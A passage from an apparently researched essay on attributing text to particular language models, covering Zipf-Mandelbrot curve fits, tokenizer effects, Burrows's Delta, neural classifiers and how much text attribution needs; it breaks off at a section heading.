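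Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii studied two collections of student essays, each with human writing that can serve as a control for the AI writing. An open model wrote the AI essays in the first collection, and ChatGPT wrote those in the second. The fitted q of the AI essays was 1.6 lower in the second collection than in the first, while the q of the human essays was 6.9 lower. Different students, assignments and levels of education changed the human value by more than four times as much as the AI value changed, so there is no good reason to credit the AI difference to the models.

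Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii concluded that spelling mistakes also explain part of the difference between the human and AI curves, though probably not most of it. Each new misspelling counts as a new rare word, and all 20 of the student essays they checked by hand in the first collection had mistakes. In one essay, which spells "technology" as "tnachnolige" and in several other ways, 57.6% of the words were outside the thousand most common.

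Rare words don't look like a more reliable fingerprint, because their frequencies separated AI from human writing in only one of the same two collections. In the first, these frequencies fell much faster in the AI essays, with an exponent of 2.41 against 1.59 for the students. In the second, both groups had an exponent of about 1.5.

### Unequal amounts of text

GPT-5.1 has the highest s in the table, but its corpus was three times the size of Llama's, and longer samples tend to have steeper curves, as Hardy's did.

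The sizes of the other four corpora can be estimated from the fits, because the frequencies on a fitted curve should add up to roughly the number of tokens in the corpus. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin list the constant C for each model alongside q and s. Assuming about 10,000 distinct tokens per corpus, the sums come to about 145,000 tokens for Gemini, 110,000 for Mistral, 100,000 for Claude and 80,000 for Qwen. The same method is accurate to within about a tenth for GPT-5.1 and Llama, whose sizes are known. By these estimates, the three largest corpora have the three highest exponents, in the same order (1.03 for Gemini, 1.02 for Mistral and 1.00 for Claude).

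We would expect this if s partly measured the amount of text. Six models are too few to be sure, and Claude does not fit the pattern, since it has the lowest s but not the smallest corpus. Cutting every corpus to 77,000 tokens and fitting again would easily settle the matter.

Researchers disagree about why exponents change with text length. *A scaling law beyond Zipf's law and its relation to Heaps' law* (2013) argues that the distribution of word frequencies keeps the same shape at every length. On this view, the exponent only seems to change because the distribution bends slightly on logarithmic axes and longer texts reveal more of the bend. Either way, an auditor has the same problem, because the fitted exponent still depends on text length.

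In *Bias in Zipf's Law Estimators*, Pilgrim and Hills (2020) showed that the usual maximum-likelihood method of fitting rank-frequency data gives biased estimates, because the ranks come from the same counts that the formula is fitted to. If a writer uses two words equally often, one will still occur more often in a given sample by chance and get the higher rank. The usual calculation treats that rank as if it were known in advance. Pilgrim and Hills developed an alternative that reduced the bias for artificial data, but biases remained when they applied it to real language. The bias would do little harm to a comparison if it were the same for all six models, but it may not be, because their corpora differ so much in size.

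### The choice of tokenizer

A tokenizer is the program that divides text into tokens. Many models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. If "t" and "h" are often adjacent, they become "th", which may later merge with "e" to make "the". After thousands of merges, common words are single tokens, while rarer words are still split into several.

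The number of byte-pair encoding merges affects the curve. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, applied the merges one at a time to a collection of film reviews and found that the fitted Zipf exponent moved towards 1 as merges accumulated, although the text stayed the same. He, Zeng and Jiang (2025), in *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law*, report that a straight line on logarithmic axes also fitted better when the vocabulary was larger. The R² was 0.69 with 2,000 tokens and 0.94 with 40,000.

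The tokenization algorithm seems to matter less than the size of the vocabulary. *Pragmatic Constraint on Distributional Semantics* (2022) compared byte-pair encoding with WordPiece and Unigram on a large sample of Wikipedia and found no major differences in the curves. This suggests that the algorithm has little effect on the general shape, but attribution depends on small differences in q, which the algorithm could still affect.

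How words are counted can also have large effects. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) compared a memoir generated by ChatGPT with an equally long part of *The Education of Henry Adams*, the American historian's autobiography. He fitted a curve to each text twice, once counting every word form separately and once merging related forms such as "go" and "went".

| Text | q, forms separate | q, forms merged |
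|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memoir | 1.44 | 2.70 |
| *The Education of Henry Adams* | 1.02 | 1.92 |

ChatGPT's q is higher than Adams's whether word forms are counted separately or merged. But ChatGPT's q for separate forms is lower than Adams's for merged forms. Merging raised ChatGPT's q by 1.26, more than the gap between any two neighbouring models in Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin's table. The methods differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that values from different studies should not be combined.

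Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin respond to the tokenizer problem by saying that an auditor can choose one tokenizer and use it for every text. This is a good answer for attribution, which only requires treating the texts alike, but it makes 1.74 the q of Claude's output when divided with Llama 3.1's vocabulary, rather than a property of Claude alone. They acknowledge not testing whether the models would be equally far apart with each model's own tokenizer. Another shared tokenizer might also change the gaps, and a gap of 0.11 could easily disappear or change sign.

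### Training data and decoding settings

The six models probably learned from much of the same web text. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin accept that this partly explains why the models' curves have the same general shape. They argue that it cannot explain the differences in q, because near-copies would have nearly equal values, and that something after the shared data must therefore have separated the models. This answers the worry that the models all write alike, but it does not show what causes the differences. The possible causes they list include alignment training and model size, but also the provider's default decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token.

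A provider can change decoding settings without changing the model. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin fixed the temperature but left repetition penalties and the limits on which tokens the software may draw at each provider's defaults. They say decoding could overturn their result only if it were a dominant cause of the differences, because the spread between models is more than ten times the bootstrap noise.

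This reply does not work because the bootstrap resampled text that each model had produced under one set of settings, so its deviations don't show what other settings would do. They would be just as small if decoding explained most of the spread. There is also reason to expect decoding to have some effect, because Mikhaylovskiy found in *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* that Zipf's law holds for generated text only within a narrow range of temperatures, and that this range differs between models.

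The evidence on compression has a similar gap. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin ran Llama with its weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory, and the formula still fitted with an R² above 0.94. They conclude that the formula holds after rounding. An auditor would need to know whether rounding changes q, which requires fitting the formula to the unrounded model's output too.

Some of the other uses they propose for q and s are hard to reconcile with identifying models. They suggest monitoring the two numbers to detect damage from fine-tuning, a wrong temperature setting, a change in the kinds of prompts users send, or bypassed safeguards. These ideas are mostly untested, but if they are right, q can change for many reasons while the model stays the same, so a customer who sees it change cannot conclude that the seller has substituted another model.

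### Whether the curve survives paraphrasing

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also suggest that curves may be harder to disguise than other features. They argue that a paraphraser might fool a trained classifier but could not easily keep a passage's meaning while hitting a target q and s. They did not test this, and their argument is about detecting machine-written text, not identifying which model wrote it.

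Suppose they are right, and Llama paraphrases a passage by Claude. If Llama cannot give the passage a human-looking curve, a detector may still recognise it as AI-generated. But the detector could identify Claude only if the passage kept Claude's q and s after Llama had rewritten every sentence, and the difficulty of reaching a chosen target is no evidence that it would. Someone who wants to hide Claude's involvement does not need to reach a particular target, because any values sufficiently unlike Claude's will do, including Llama's own.

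The best evidence is mostly about models rewriting human text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) compared human and AI text in nine collections. In eight, a model had rewritten existing documents, and in the ninth it had answered questions. The study fitted one exponent to common words and another to rarer words. The AI text had a lower exponent than the human text for common words in eight of the nine collections, and a higher one for rarer words in all nine.

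Rewriting therefore seems to change the curve in a fairly consistent direction, which supports Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin on detection. It also makes attribution harder, because the rewritten text took on features of the rewriter instead of keeping those of the original author. The curve might change less when one model rewrites another's text, since the two models' curves would be more alike to begin with, but that similarity would also make the models harder to tell apart.

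Curves have one advantage over word-frequency profiles. If someone replaces every "however" in a text with "nevertheless", and "nevertheless" did not already appear there, the ranked counts stay the same, and so do q and s. A profile that included either word would change. But paraphrasers rarely substitute words so consistently, and they also merge sentences, cut phrases and add new ones.

### The missing error rates

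To show that q and s can identify models, a researcher would have to set aside some texts, fit each one, assign it to the model with the closest values and count the mistakes. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin did not do this. They say the method's rates of false positives and false negatives are "quantifiable", but they leave measuring them to future work. They also say the method needs studies of deliberate evasion before anyone uses it. Distances in standard deviations are not a substitute for measured error rates, because the bootstrap does not account for differences in subject, length and settings between a text and the reference corpus.

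They have a commercial interest in the result because the company they run, Evolutionairy AI, is preparing a patent application on the methods. They have released their code and prompts, and the model outputs where the providers' terms allow it, so others can easily run the test. A fair version would use texts of equal length on subjects that the reference corpora do not cover. It should also compare how often q and s identify the right model with how often counts of particular words alone do so on the same texts.

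## Telling models apart by which words they favour

An editor can use Burrows's Delta to compare the words themselves, not only the shape of their frequency curve. John Burrows, a pioneer of computational stylistics, published it in 2002 to help identify a text's likely author. According to Janicijevic, Delta and its variants have since become the standard baseline in the field. The method needs only word counts and simple arithmetic.

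### How Burrows's Delta works

The editor first collects texts from each candidate model and chooses which words to count. There is no official list, but Suddaby and Ross explain in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) that analysts commonly take the 100 or 200 most frequent words in the whole collection, which are mostly function words. Suddaby and Ross left out pronouns, which Mosteller and Wallace had also distrusted.

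For each text, the editor then divides the count of each word by the total number of words. This gives the word's relative frequency, p. The next step is to standardise it:

$$z = \frac{p - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the word's average frequency across the comparison texts, and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much the frequency varies from text to text. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of the words in the editor's passage and an average of 5% in the comparison texts, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The passage then has a z-score of 1 for "the".

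Without standardising, a few very common words would dominate the result. The frequency of "the" might differ by a percentage point between two texts, while that of "however" might differ by only a twentieth of a point. Dividing each difference by that word's standard deviation, σ, puts the two words on the same scale.

Finally, the editor takes the difference between the passage's z-score and the candidate's for each of the n words, ignores the signs, and averages:

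$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i^{\text{passage}} - z_i^{\text{candidate}}\right|$$

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the closest match. Here is an example with three words and two models:

| Word | Passage | Model A | Model B | Difference from A | Difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| of | −1 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| and | 1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
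| Average (Delta) | | | | 0.23 | 1.47 |

The passage is much closer to model A, so the method picks A. It would also pick A if the distances were 2.0 and 2.1. Delta is a distance, not a probability, so unlike Mosteller and Wallace's likelihood ratios, it doesn't directly measure how strong the evidence is.

Both z-scores subtract the same average, so μ cancels out and the difference for each word is |p₁ − p₂|/σ. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, point out that dividing by σ gives extra weight to words whose frequencies normally vary little. Delta also depends on texts other than the two being compared, because every text in the comparison set affects σ. Adding a third model can therefore change the distance between the passage and model A, and Delta values from different studies are not on a common scale.

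To identify which company's model wrote the passage, the editor can build one profile per company or one per model. Separate profiles for each model seem safer. If one of a company's models uses "the" unusually often and another uses it unusually rarely, a combined profile would show an average rate that fits neither. With separate profiles, the editor can find the model closest to the passage and then name its developer.

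Delta compares the frequency of the same word in each text, so it keeps the information that sorting discards. One of the two texts from earlier uses "the", "and" and "of" 5, 3 and 2 times, and the other uses them 2, 3 and 5 times. Their rank-frequency curves are identical, but Delta finds differences of 30, 0 and 30 percentage points. If σ is 10 points for each word, the Delta between the texts is 2.

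### Delta applied to ChatGPT and Gemini

In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka describes using Delta on a public dataset of several hundred short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. The texts were nearly equal in length. A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts had a distance of 0.92 from the whole ChatGPT collection and 1.49 from the Gemini collection. A random tenth of the Gemini texts had a distance of 0.84 from the whole Gemini collection and 1.45 from the ChatGPT collection.

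This test was a little too easy, because each sample seems to have been part of the collection it matched. If the sample makes up a tenth of the collection, its distance from the whole collection is only 90% of its distance from the other texts. Without the overlap, the distances of 0.92 and 0.84 would then be about 1.02 and 0.93, still well below 1.49 and 1.45. So the two models' word use did differ on this subject. But each sample pooled many texts, so the result does not show how often Delta would identify the source of a single text.

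Some of the difference was in content words. ChatGPT used "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", while Gemini did the reverse. The phrase "high blood sugar" occurred 158 times in Gemini's texts and 25 times in ChatGPT's. These preferences help identify which model wrote another text about diabetes, but not a text on an unrelated subject such as tax.

Delta averages a separate contribution from each word, so an analyst can check for this problem by listing the words that contribute most, as Pronin and Kazartsev recommend. They did this for Tolstoy and Dostoevsky, and confirmed that removing the top words brought the two authors closer together. If the editor's list is full of medical terms, the match may reflect the subject more than the model.

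### Rank-Turbulence Delta

Ranks can also be useful as long as the analyst keeps track of which word has which rank. Pronin and Kazartsev proposed a measure of this kind, Rank-Turbulence Delta, in April 2026. They divide each word's frequency by its σ, as Burrows's Delta does, and then rank the words within each text. If a word has rank r₁ in one text and r₂ in the other, its contribution to the distance is

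$$\left|\frac{1}{r_1^{\alpha}} - \frac{1}{r_2^{\alpha}}\right|^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

The measure is the sum of these contributions divided by a normalising total, which keeps it between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the rankings are identical.

Suppose "the", "and" and "of" have ranks 1, 2 and 3 in one text and 3, 2 and 1 in another. With α = 1, "the" and "of" each contribute √(1 − 1/3), or about 0.82, and "and" contributes nothing. After normalising, the distance is about 0.47. Comparing the sorted curves could give zero for the same texts.

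A smaller setting of α gives more weight to less common words. When α is large, only changes near the top of the ranking have much effect. Pronin and Kazartsev got their best results with small or intermediate values and a list of 500 to 2,000 words. They conclude that moderately common words, and not only the most common ones, carry much of the information about style.

The measure was tested on 75 novels in each of English, French and German, by 25 authors per language, and on 639 Russian literary works by 89 authors. It performed about as well as Cosine Delta, a strong variant of Burrows's method that compares the directions of two profiles instead of the sizes of their differences. All of these authors were human, so how well the measure separates language models is an open question.

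It may also suit novels better than short passages. A 500-word passage contains at most 500 different words, so at least three quarters of a 2,000-word list would have a count of zero and tie for last place. Many of the rest would occur only once, so their ranks would depend largely on chance.

### Why models from the same family write alike

If the editor's passage matches one of Meta's Llama models, the match could point to that model in particular or to Llama models in general. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of similarity in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, using five public datasets of human and AI text. The AI passages were roughly 300 to 500 words long.

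Researchers measured the frequencies of common words, parts of speech, names of people and places, and types of phrase. They compared models with human writers using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two frequency distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. For common words, the three sizes of LLaMA had almost identical divergences from human text: 0.0522, 0.0520 and 0.0523. The three sizes also used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech at similar frequencies.

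These figures are weaker evidence of family resemblance than they look, because two models can differ from human writing by the same amount while favouring different words. In the same dataset, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Google's largest T5 model had nearly identical divergences for common words (0.0509 and 0.0510), although they belong to different families.

A second experiment is more convincing. McGovern and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human text from one model's text and then tested it on other models. When the new model came from the same family but wrote in an unfamiliar domain, such as fan fiction instead of news, the share of AI texts that the classifier caught fell by only 0.01. When the new model came from a different family but wrote in a familiar domain, the share fell by 0.62. For these features, family mattered much more than subject. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin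 found the opposite for rank-frequency curves. (Subject is not always so harmless. On another dataset, leaving one domain out of the training lowered average accuracy, as measured by the F1 score, from 0.985 to 0.818. F1 combines the share of a source's texts that a classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that source that are right.)

Models in a family usually share training data and methods, and McGovern and colleagues suggest that the data may directly cause their resemblance. This is plausible, and Sun and colleagues found that two different base models became much harder to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues. But models in the same family can still differ in style. For common words, the divergences of Meta's OPT models ranged from 0.038 to 0.108, a much wider spread than LLaMA's.

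Models in the same family write alike, which makes the company easier to identify but the specific model harder. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on four sizes of Qwen2.5, and it identified the right size 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Further training to follow instructions changed the style more than size did. The classifier distinguished the 7-billion-parameter base model from its instruction-trained version 96.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

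McGovern and colleagues also tested attribution directly, with a classifier that combined many small decision trees and used short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech. It reached average F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.91 on two datasets, each with human text and text from two models. The models included ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Flan-T5.

Word sequences were the least useful of these features when used alone. In a detection test on text by GPT-J, an early open model, F1 was 0.77 with sequences of two to four words, 0.88 with sequences of parts of speech and 0.96 with sequences of characters. McGovern and colleagues think word sequences did poorly because they depend heavily on topic. The test did not count single words, so it does not show that common words are uninformative. Character sequences also capture short words. For example, "of" with a space on each side occurs almost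 every time the word is used.

### Shuffling the words

The best evidence that word frequencies distinguish models comes from an experiment in which Sun and colleagues destroyed everything else. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 responses from each. They used 10,000 to train a neural classifier and kept the rest for testing. The classifier reached its 97.1% accuracy on complete responses. They then trained new classifiers on altered versions of the same responses:

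| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete response | 97.1% |
| Words in order, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| (Guessing) | 20% |

Shuffling a text's words keeps each word's count but destroys phrases, grammar and the order of ideas. A classifier that is right 88.9% of the time on shuffled text therefore relies mainly on word frequencies. All five models answered the same prompts, so a difference in subject cannot explain the result.

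Shuffling also preserves response length, which differs between models, but length is probably not the main explanation. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues asked four open models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and accuracy on the full text fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

Restoring word order, punctuation and formatting raises accuracy from 88.9% to 97.1%, which eliminates about three quarters of the errors. Formatting alone gives 73.1%, so the evidence from words and from formatting clearly overlaps, and often either would be enough to identify the model. The 97.1% therefore cannot be divided into a share for words and a share for formatting.

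Logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up, did nearly as well as the neural classifier on shuffled text. It reached 85.5% using single words and pairs of adjacent words. Judging by its weights, the most characteristic expressions included "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "here", "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

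Some of these favoured words and phrases are ways of starting an answer. The neural classifier could identify the model about half the time from the first token alone. The opening would help little with the editor's passage if someone had pasted in only the body of the response. It is probably not the only signal, though, because Sun and colleagues also found accuracy above 90% on text that another model had paraphrased or translated.

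### Separating words from formatting

Modarres and colleagues compared different kinds of evidence on eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They trained a separate logistic regression on each set of features, then repeated the test after cropping the beginning and end of each response and removing all formatting, capital letters and punctuation.

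| Features | Complete responses | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Words, word pairs and short character sequences | 80.1% | 67.8% |
| Vocabulary statistics and grammar | 60.7% | 49.6% |
| Length, layout, punctuation and repetition | 52.4% | 25.6% |
| All of these plus a measure of meaning | 81.4% | 67.0% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 12.5%. Adding all the other features to words and character sequences improves accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points on complete responses, and slightly reduces it after the removal.

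However, the 80.1% figure reflects punctuation as well as words, because the character sequences in the complete responses include punctuation marks. The 67.8% figure is a better estimate of what wording contributes. Layout and punctuation are useful when present, but they are the easiest features for a person or a website to remove. A magazine's house style would change many of them even if nobody were trying to hide the source.

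Formatting still affects the word counts after it is removed from a text. Sun and colleagues found that Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. They don't explain why, but it is possibly because Claude wrote more clipped lists. In one of their examples, ChatGPT gives marketing advice in full sentences, while Claude gives it in short phrases. In another, Claude lists the ingredients of a recipe with almost no function words.

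If Claude uses "the" less often because its responses contain lists, most of the difference could disappear in its essays. An editor who profiled Claude from its chat responses would then be looking for the wrong habit. Counting function words only within complete sentences would be a simple way to check this.

Neither study shows how well the most common words alone would distinguish models. Sun and colleagues shuffled every word, including rare ones. Modarres and colleagues used vocabulary and grammar features that cover function words, but only among 17 general measures of vocabulary, too few to include a separate rate for each common word. A test that kept only 100 or 200 function words would be closer to what Delta measures.

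*Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) comes closer to this. It compares fourteen models by their 150 most frequent words, excluding any word missing from more than half of the files. Principal component analysis then condenses the 150 frequencies into a few combined measures, so that similar texts appear close together on a plot. Such a plot can show whether models form separate groups, but it does not give an error rate for naming the source of a new text. Each point also represents 10,000 words, twenty times as many as the editor has, and the plotted texts are all about health misinformation.

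### Neural classifiers and FDLLM

A neural classifier can learn from word order and from combinations of features that researchers didn't think to count. In one of the larger tests, *FDLLM*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 90,000 texts from 20 models, half in English and half in Chinese, using prompts built from random combinations of words. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to identify which model wrote each text. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

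Other trained classifiers scored between 44% and 75% on the same data. Methods that reduce a text to a few statistics, such as how predictable its tokens are to a language model, scored only 6% to 11%. Researchers designed most of these methods for detection. The methods are poor at attribution for much the same reason as q and s: two models can have similar overall statistics even if they differ in how often they use particular words.

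Fu and colleagues did not include Delta or any other plain word count among the methods they compared, so their results don't show how much of the 96.6% required a neural network. Sun and colleagues tried both approaches on the same five models. With punctuation and formatting removed, the neural classifier was right 95.1% of the time. Logistic regression on words and word pairs made about three times as many mistakes but was still right 85.5% of the time.

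One test suggests that Fu and colleagues' classifier did not depend on a handful of unusual words. Replacing only three or five of the rarest content words in each text with synonyms caused a wrong attribution less than 7% of the time. This is consistent with a signal spread across many words, but the classifier might also have used sentence structure, which the substitutions barely changed.

High accuracy on one dataset did not carry over well to another. FDLLM's accuracy fell to 50% on answers to questions from Quora, which is still ten times the rate for guessing and above the 44% reached by the best competing method. When Fu and colleagues trained the classifier on the Quora answers and tested it on their main dataset, its F1 score was only 0.19. They attribute part of the difficulty to the popular questions, which different models answered very similarly.

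Word counts help an editor explain a decision, because the editor can show an author or a colleague which words produced the match, and they can question whether those words are relevant. Accuracy figures do not capture this advantage. A neural classifier gives a name and a score, but how it reached them is much harder to inspect, so it is also harder to notice when it has relied on the text's subject or formatting.

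### Older models and fixed lists of candidates

All of these attribution tests were closed-set, meaning the classifier chose from a fixed list of models. Fu and colleagues report 95.6% accuracy on "unseen" models, including GPT-4.1 and Microsoft's Phi-4, but they first gave the classifier extra training on samples from those models. This shows that models are easy to add to the list, but not that the classifier can recognise when a text comes from a model that isn't on it.

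Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the true source is not among the candidates. They added Phi-4 to their original five models, then left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other five, and gave it responses from the missing one. When Grok was missing, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its responses to ChatGPT. Such consistency could easily persuade someone that ChatGPT was the source. Delta has the same problem, because one candidate will always have the smallest distance even if none of them produced the text.

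The models in the older studies are also out of date. McGovern and colleagues worked with GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries, and Fu and colleagues' list includes Llama 2. Sun and colleagues' five models all date from 2024. Modarres and colleagues' test is from October 2026, but several of its models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind their developers' latest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low rate of "the" is therefore no reason to expect a low rate from Claude Fable 5.2.

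The methods may still work on newer models if the editor collects new samples, because recent models still have recognisable styles. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, although it read the texts rather than counting words.

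## How much text an attribution needs

### The sampling error of a word's frequency

In the editor's 500-word passage, "the" appears 30 times, or 6% of the words. At the comparison texts' average of 5%, it would appear 25 times. The editor can't judge whether that difference of five is meaningful without knowing how much the count would vary by chance.

The simplest model treats each word as an independent draw that comes out as "the" with probability p. Score a draw 1 if it is "the" and 0 if it is not. The average score is p, and the variance, meaning the average squared distance from p, is

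$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent draws add up, so the count in n words has a variance of np(1 − p). The word's frequency is the count divided by n, and its standard deviation, called the sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.05 and n = 500, the sampling error is about 0.01, or one percentage point. The editor's difference is also one percentage point, so it could easily be chance. The comparison texts have a sampling error too, but with 100,000 words it is only 0.07 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as much text.

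Rarer words are even less informative one at a time. A word that a model uses once per thousand words has a 61% chance of not appearing in the passage. The hundredth most common word in English is roughly that frequent, so if the editor uses Delta with a list of 200 words, about half of them will usually appear once or not at all.

### GPT-5.1 against Claude Sonnet 4.6

The same formula shows how much text it takes to tell two real models apart by their most common token. On a Zipf-Mandelbrot curve with 10,000 different tokens, the top token's share of the text is

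$$p(1) = \frac{(1+q)^{-s}}{\sum_{r=1}^{10{,}000}(r+q)^{-s}}$$

With the q and s that Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin fitted, this is about 3.1% for GPT-5.1 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. (Their fits are least accurate for the most common tokens, so these shares are only illustrative.)

In 500 tokens, the top token should therefore appear about 15 times if GPT-5.1 wrote the text and 18 times if Claude did. The standard deviation of each count is about 4. Choosing the model with the closer expected count would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

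For the two frequencies to be two standard deviations apart, the text has to be long enough that

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.032}{n}} = 0.0047$$

which gives n of roughly 6,000 tokens, or perhaps 4,500 words. Even then, the midpoint between the two expected counts is only one standard deviation from each, so the guess would still be wrong about 16% of the time.

The whole curve carries much more information than its top point if the tokens are independent draws and the analyst knows each token's rank in advance. The likelihood ratios of the individual tokens can then be multiplied together. For these two curves, the average token favours the true source by a factor of only about 1.0076, but over 500 tokens that compounds to about 45. An ideal classifier would name the right model about 91% of the time.

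A real passage meets neither condition. Its ranks come from its own counts, and most of the extra information is in tokens outside the top ten. In a passage of 500 tokens, many of these appear only once, and the passage alone doesn't show whether such a token belongs at rank 300 or 9,000. The analyst could look up its rank in a reference list, but that requires recording which word each token is, and with that information it makes more sense to compare word frequencies directly.

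The tokens in a passage are not independent, because a passage tends to repeat the words of its subject. If this clumping doubles the variance of a word's count, the analyst needs twice as much text for the same precision. Mosteller and Wallace preferred the negative binomial to the Poisson for a similar reason.

### The best that any method could do

These calculations concern particular ways of using word counts, but another limit applies to every method. Schnell (2026) derives this limit in *Who Wrote This?* for telling human from AI text, but the argument works for any two sources.

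Suppose that sources A and B are equally likely and that a judge knows exactly how probable each possible text x is under both. The judge's best strategy is to name whichever source makes the text more probable. Its accuracy is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the larger of the two probabilities. The larger of two numbers a and b is ½(a + b + |a − b|), and each source's probabilities add up to 1, so

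$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1 + D}{2}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P_A(x) - P_B(x)\right|$$

D, the total variation distance, is 0 when the sources are identical, so the judge can only guess. It is 1 only when no text could come from both sources, which is very unlikely for two models that write ordinary English.

The Federalist essays show how much the required length depends on the sources. Suppose the judge sees only how often "upon" occurs in a 500-word passage by Hamilton or Madison. At the rates Mosteller and Wallace reported, the best rule is to name Hamilton if the word appears at all, which gives a D of 0.70 and is right 85% of the time. With 2,000 words, the best rule is to name Hamilton if "upon" appears at least twice, which is right 97% of the time. "Upon" distinguishes Hamilton from Madison far better than the top token distinguishes GPT-5.1 from Claude, because Hamilton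 used the word about 18 times as often as Madison did.

More text never makes an ideal judge less accurate, because the judge can ignore the extra words. But Schnell points out that more text may not help, and that the error need not approach zero as the text gets longer. If two models differed only in how they open an answer, the text after the opening would not help tell them apart.

The guarantee is stronger for independent samples. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that D then approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, unless the two sources are identical. This helps a customer with hundreds of separate responses, but the sentences of a single passage are not independent samples.

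*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gets a similar result for a single text. It tests whether a text came from an organisation's own models or from a set of unapproved ones, and its error bounds shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. The test needs the probabilities that the candidate models assign to the text, or enough samples to estimate them. An editor rarely has either for a closed model, and usually doesn't know the prompt.

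Counting words discards their order, which can lower D but cannot raise it. A short passage may therefore contain enough evidence to identify its source even when its word counts do not. Some language models can name the developer of the model that wrote a text, with high accuracy, from under 500 words.

### Eder's experiments with novels

The most thorough evidence on how much text Delta needs comes from Maciej Eder's work on human authors. In *Does Size Matter?* (2010), he drew 500 words at random from each text in a collection by known authors and checked how often Delta identified the right one. He then repeated the test with samples of 600 words, 700 words and so on, up to 20,000.

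For 63 English novels, accuracy rose quickly with sample size and levelled off at about 5,000 words. Eder called the results below 3,000 words "simply disastrous". Most of the other collections needed between 5,000 and 10,000 words, but English and Latin poetry needed about 3,500, and Latin prose about 2,500. Changing how many different words Delta counted, or leaving out pronouns, altered the accuracy but not the length at which it levelled off.

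A second experiment used continuous passages instead of randomly chosen words. The passages did worse than random samples of the same length in every collection, especially the English novels, and their results varied more from one length to the next. The sampling-error formula assumes that the words of a passage are independent draws. If they were, the two kinds of sample should have done equally well, so this is direct evidence against that assumption. The editor's passage is continuous, so the less favourable results apply to it.

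In a fuller version published in 2015, Eder again recommended at least 5,000 words. Gorman reports in *Universal Dependencies and Author Attribution of Short Texts with Syntax Alone* that Eder found two other standard classifiers lost accuracy on short texts in much the same way as Delta. This suggests that the main problem is too little information in the word counts, not a weakness in Delta's arithmetic.

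In *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (2017), Eder asked whether one minimum length could apply to every text. He drew 100 random samples at each length from each of 100 English novels by 33 authors. Fewer than 2,000 words were enough to reliably attribute Henry James's *The Ambassadors* and several other novels. But accuracy for John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress* never really levelled off, and none of the methods, including Delta, correctly attributed Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* at any sample length.

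An editor with an anonymous text can't tell in advance which kind it is. As a partial remedy, Eder suggests checking whether repeated samples from the text all lead to the same name. If p₁ is the share of samples attributed to the first candidate, p₂ the share attributed to the second, and so on, the Simpson index is

$$\lambda = \sum_i p_i^2$$

It equals 1 when all the samples point to the same author, and 0.5 when they are split evenly between two. The results for *Catriona* were inconsistent, so an analyst would have had reason not to trust them. A high value does not guarantee a correct attribution, because a text could consistently resemble the wrong author.

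Other stylometrists are more optimistic about short texts. In *Question on sample size* (Evans and Hoover, 2018), an online discussion, the stylometrist David Hoover reports good results with 500 words and even fewer, though he agrees that results usually weaken as samples shrink. (He also mentions that when he runs the Federalist essays, No. 55 almost always goes to Hamilton. This is the disputed essay for which Mosteller and Wallace had the weakest odds in favour of Madison.)

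These views are easier to reconcile if we consider the number of candidates, since choosing between two writers with known habits takes less evidence than choosing among 33. Similarity between candidates also matters. Eder points out that Hemingway and Dickens will always be easier to tell apart than the Brontë sisters.

### Short texts by language models

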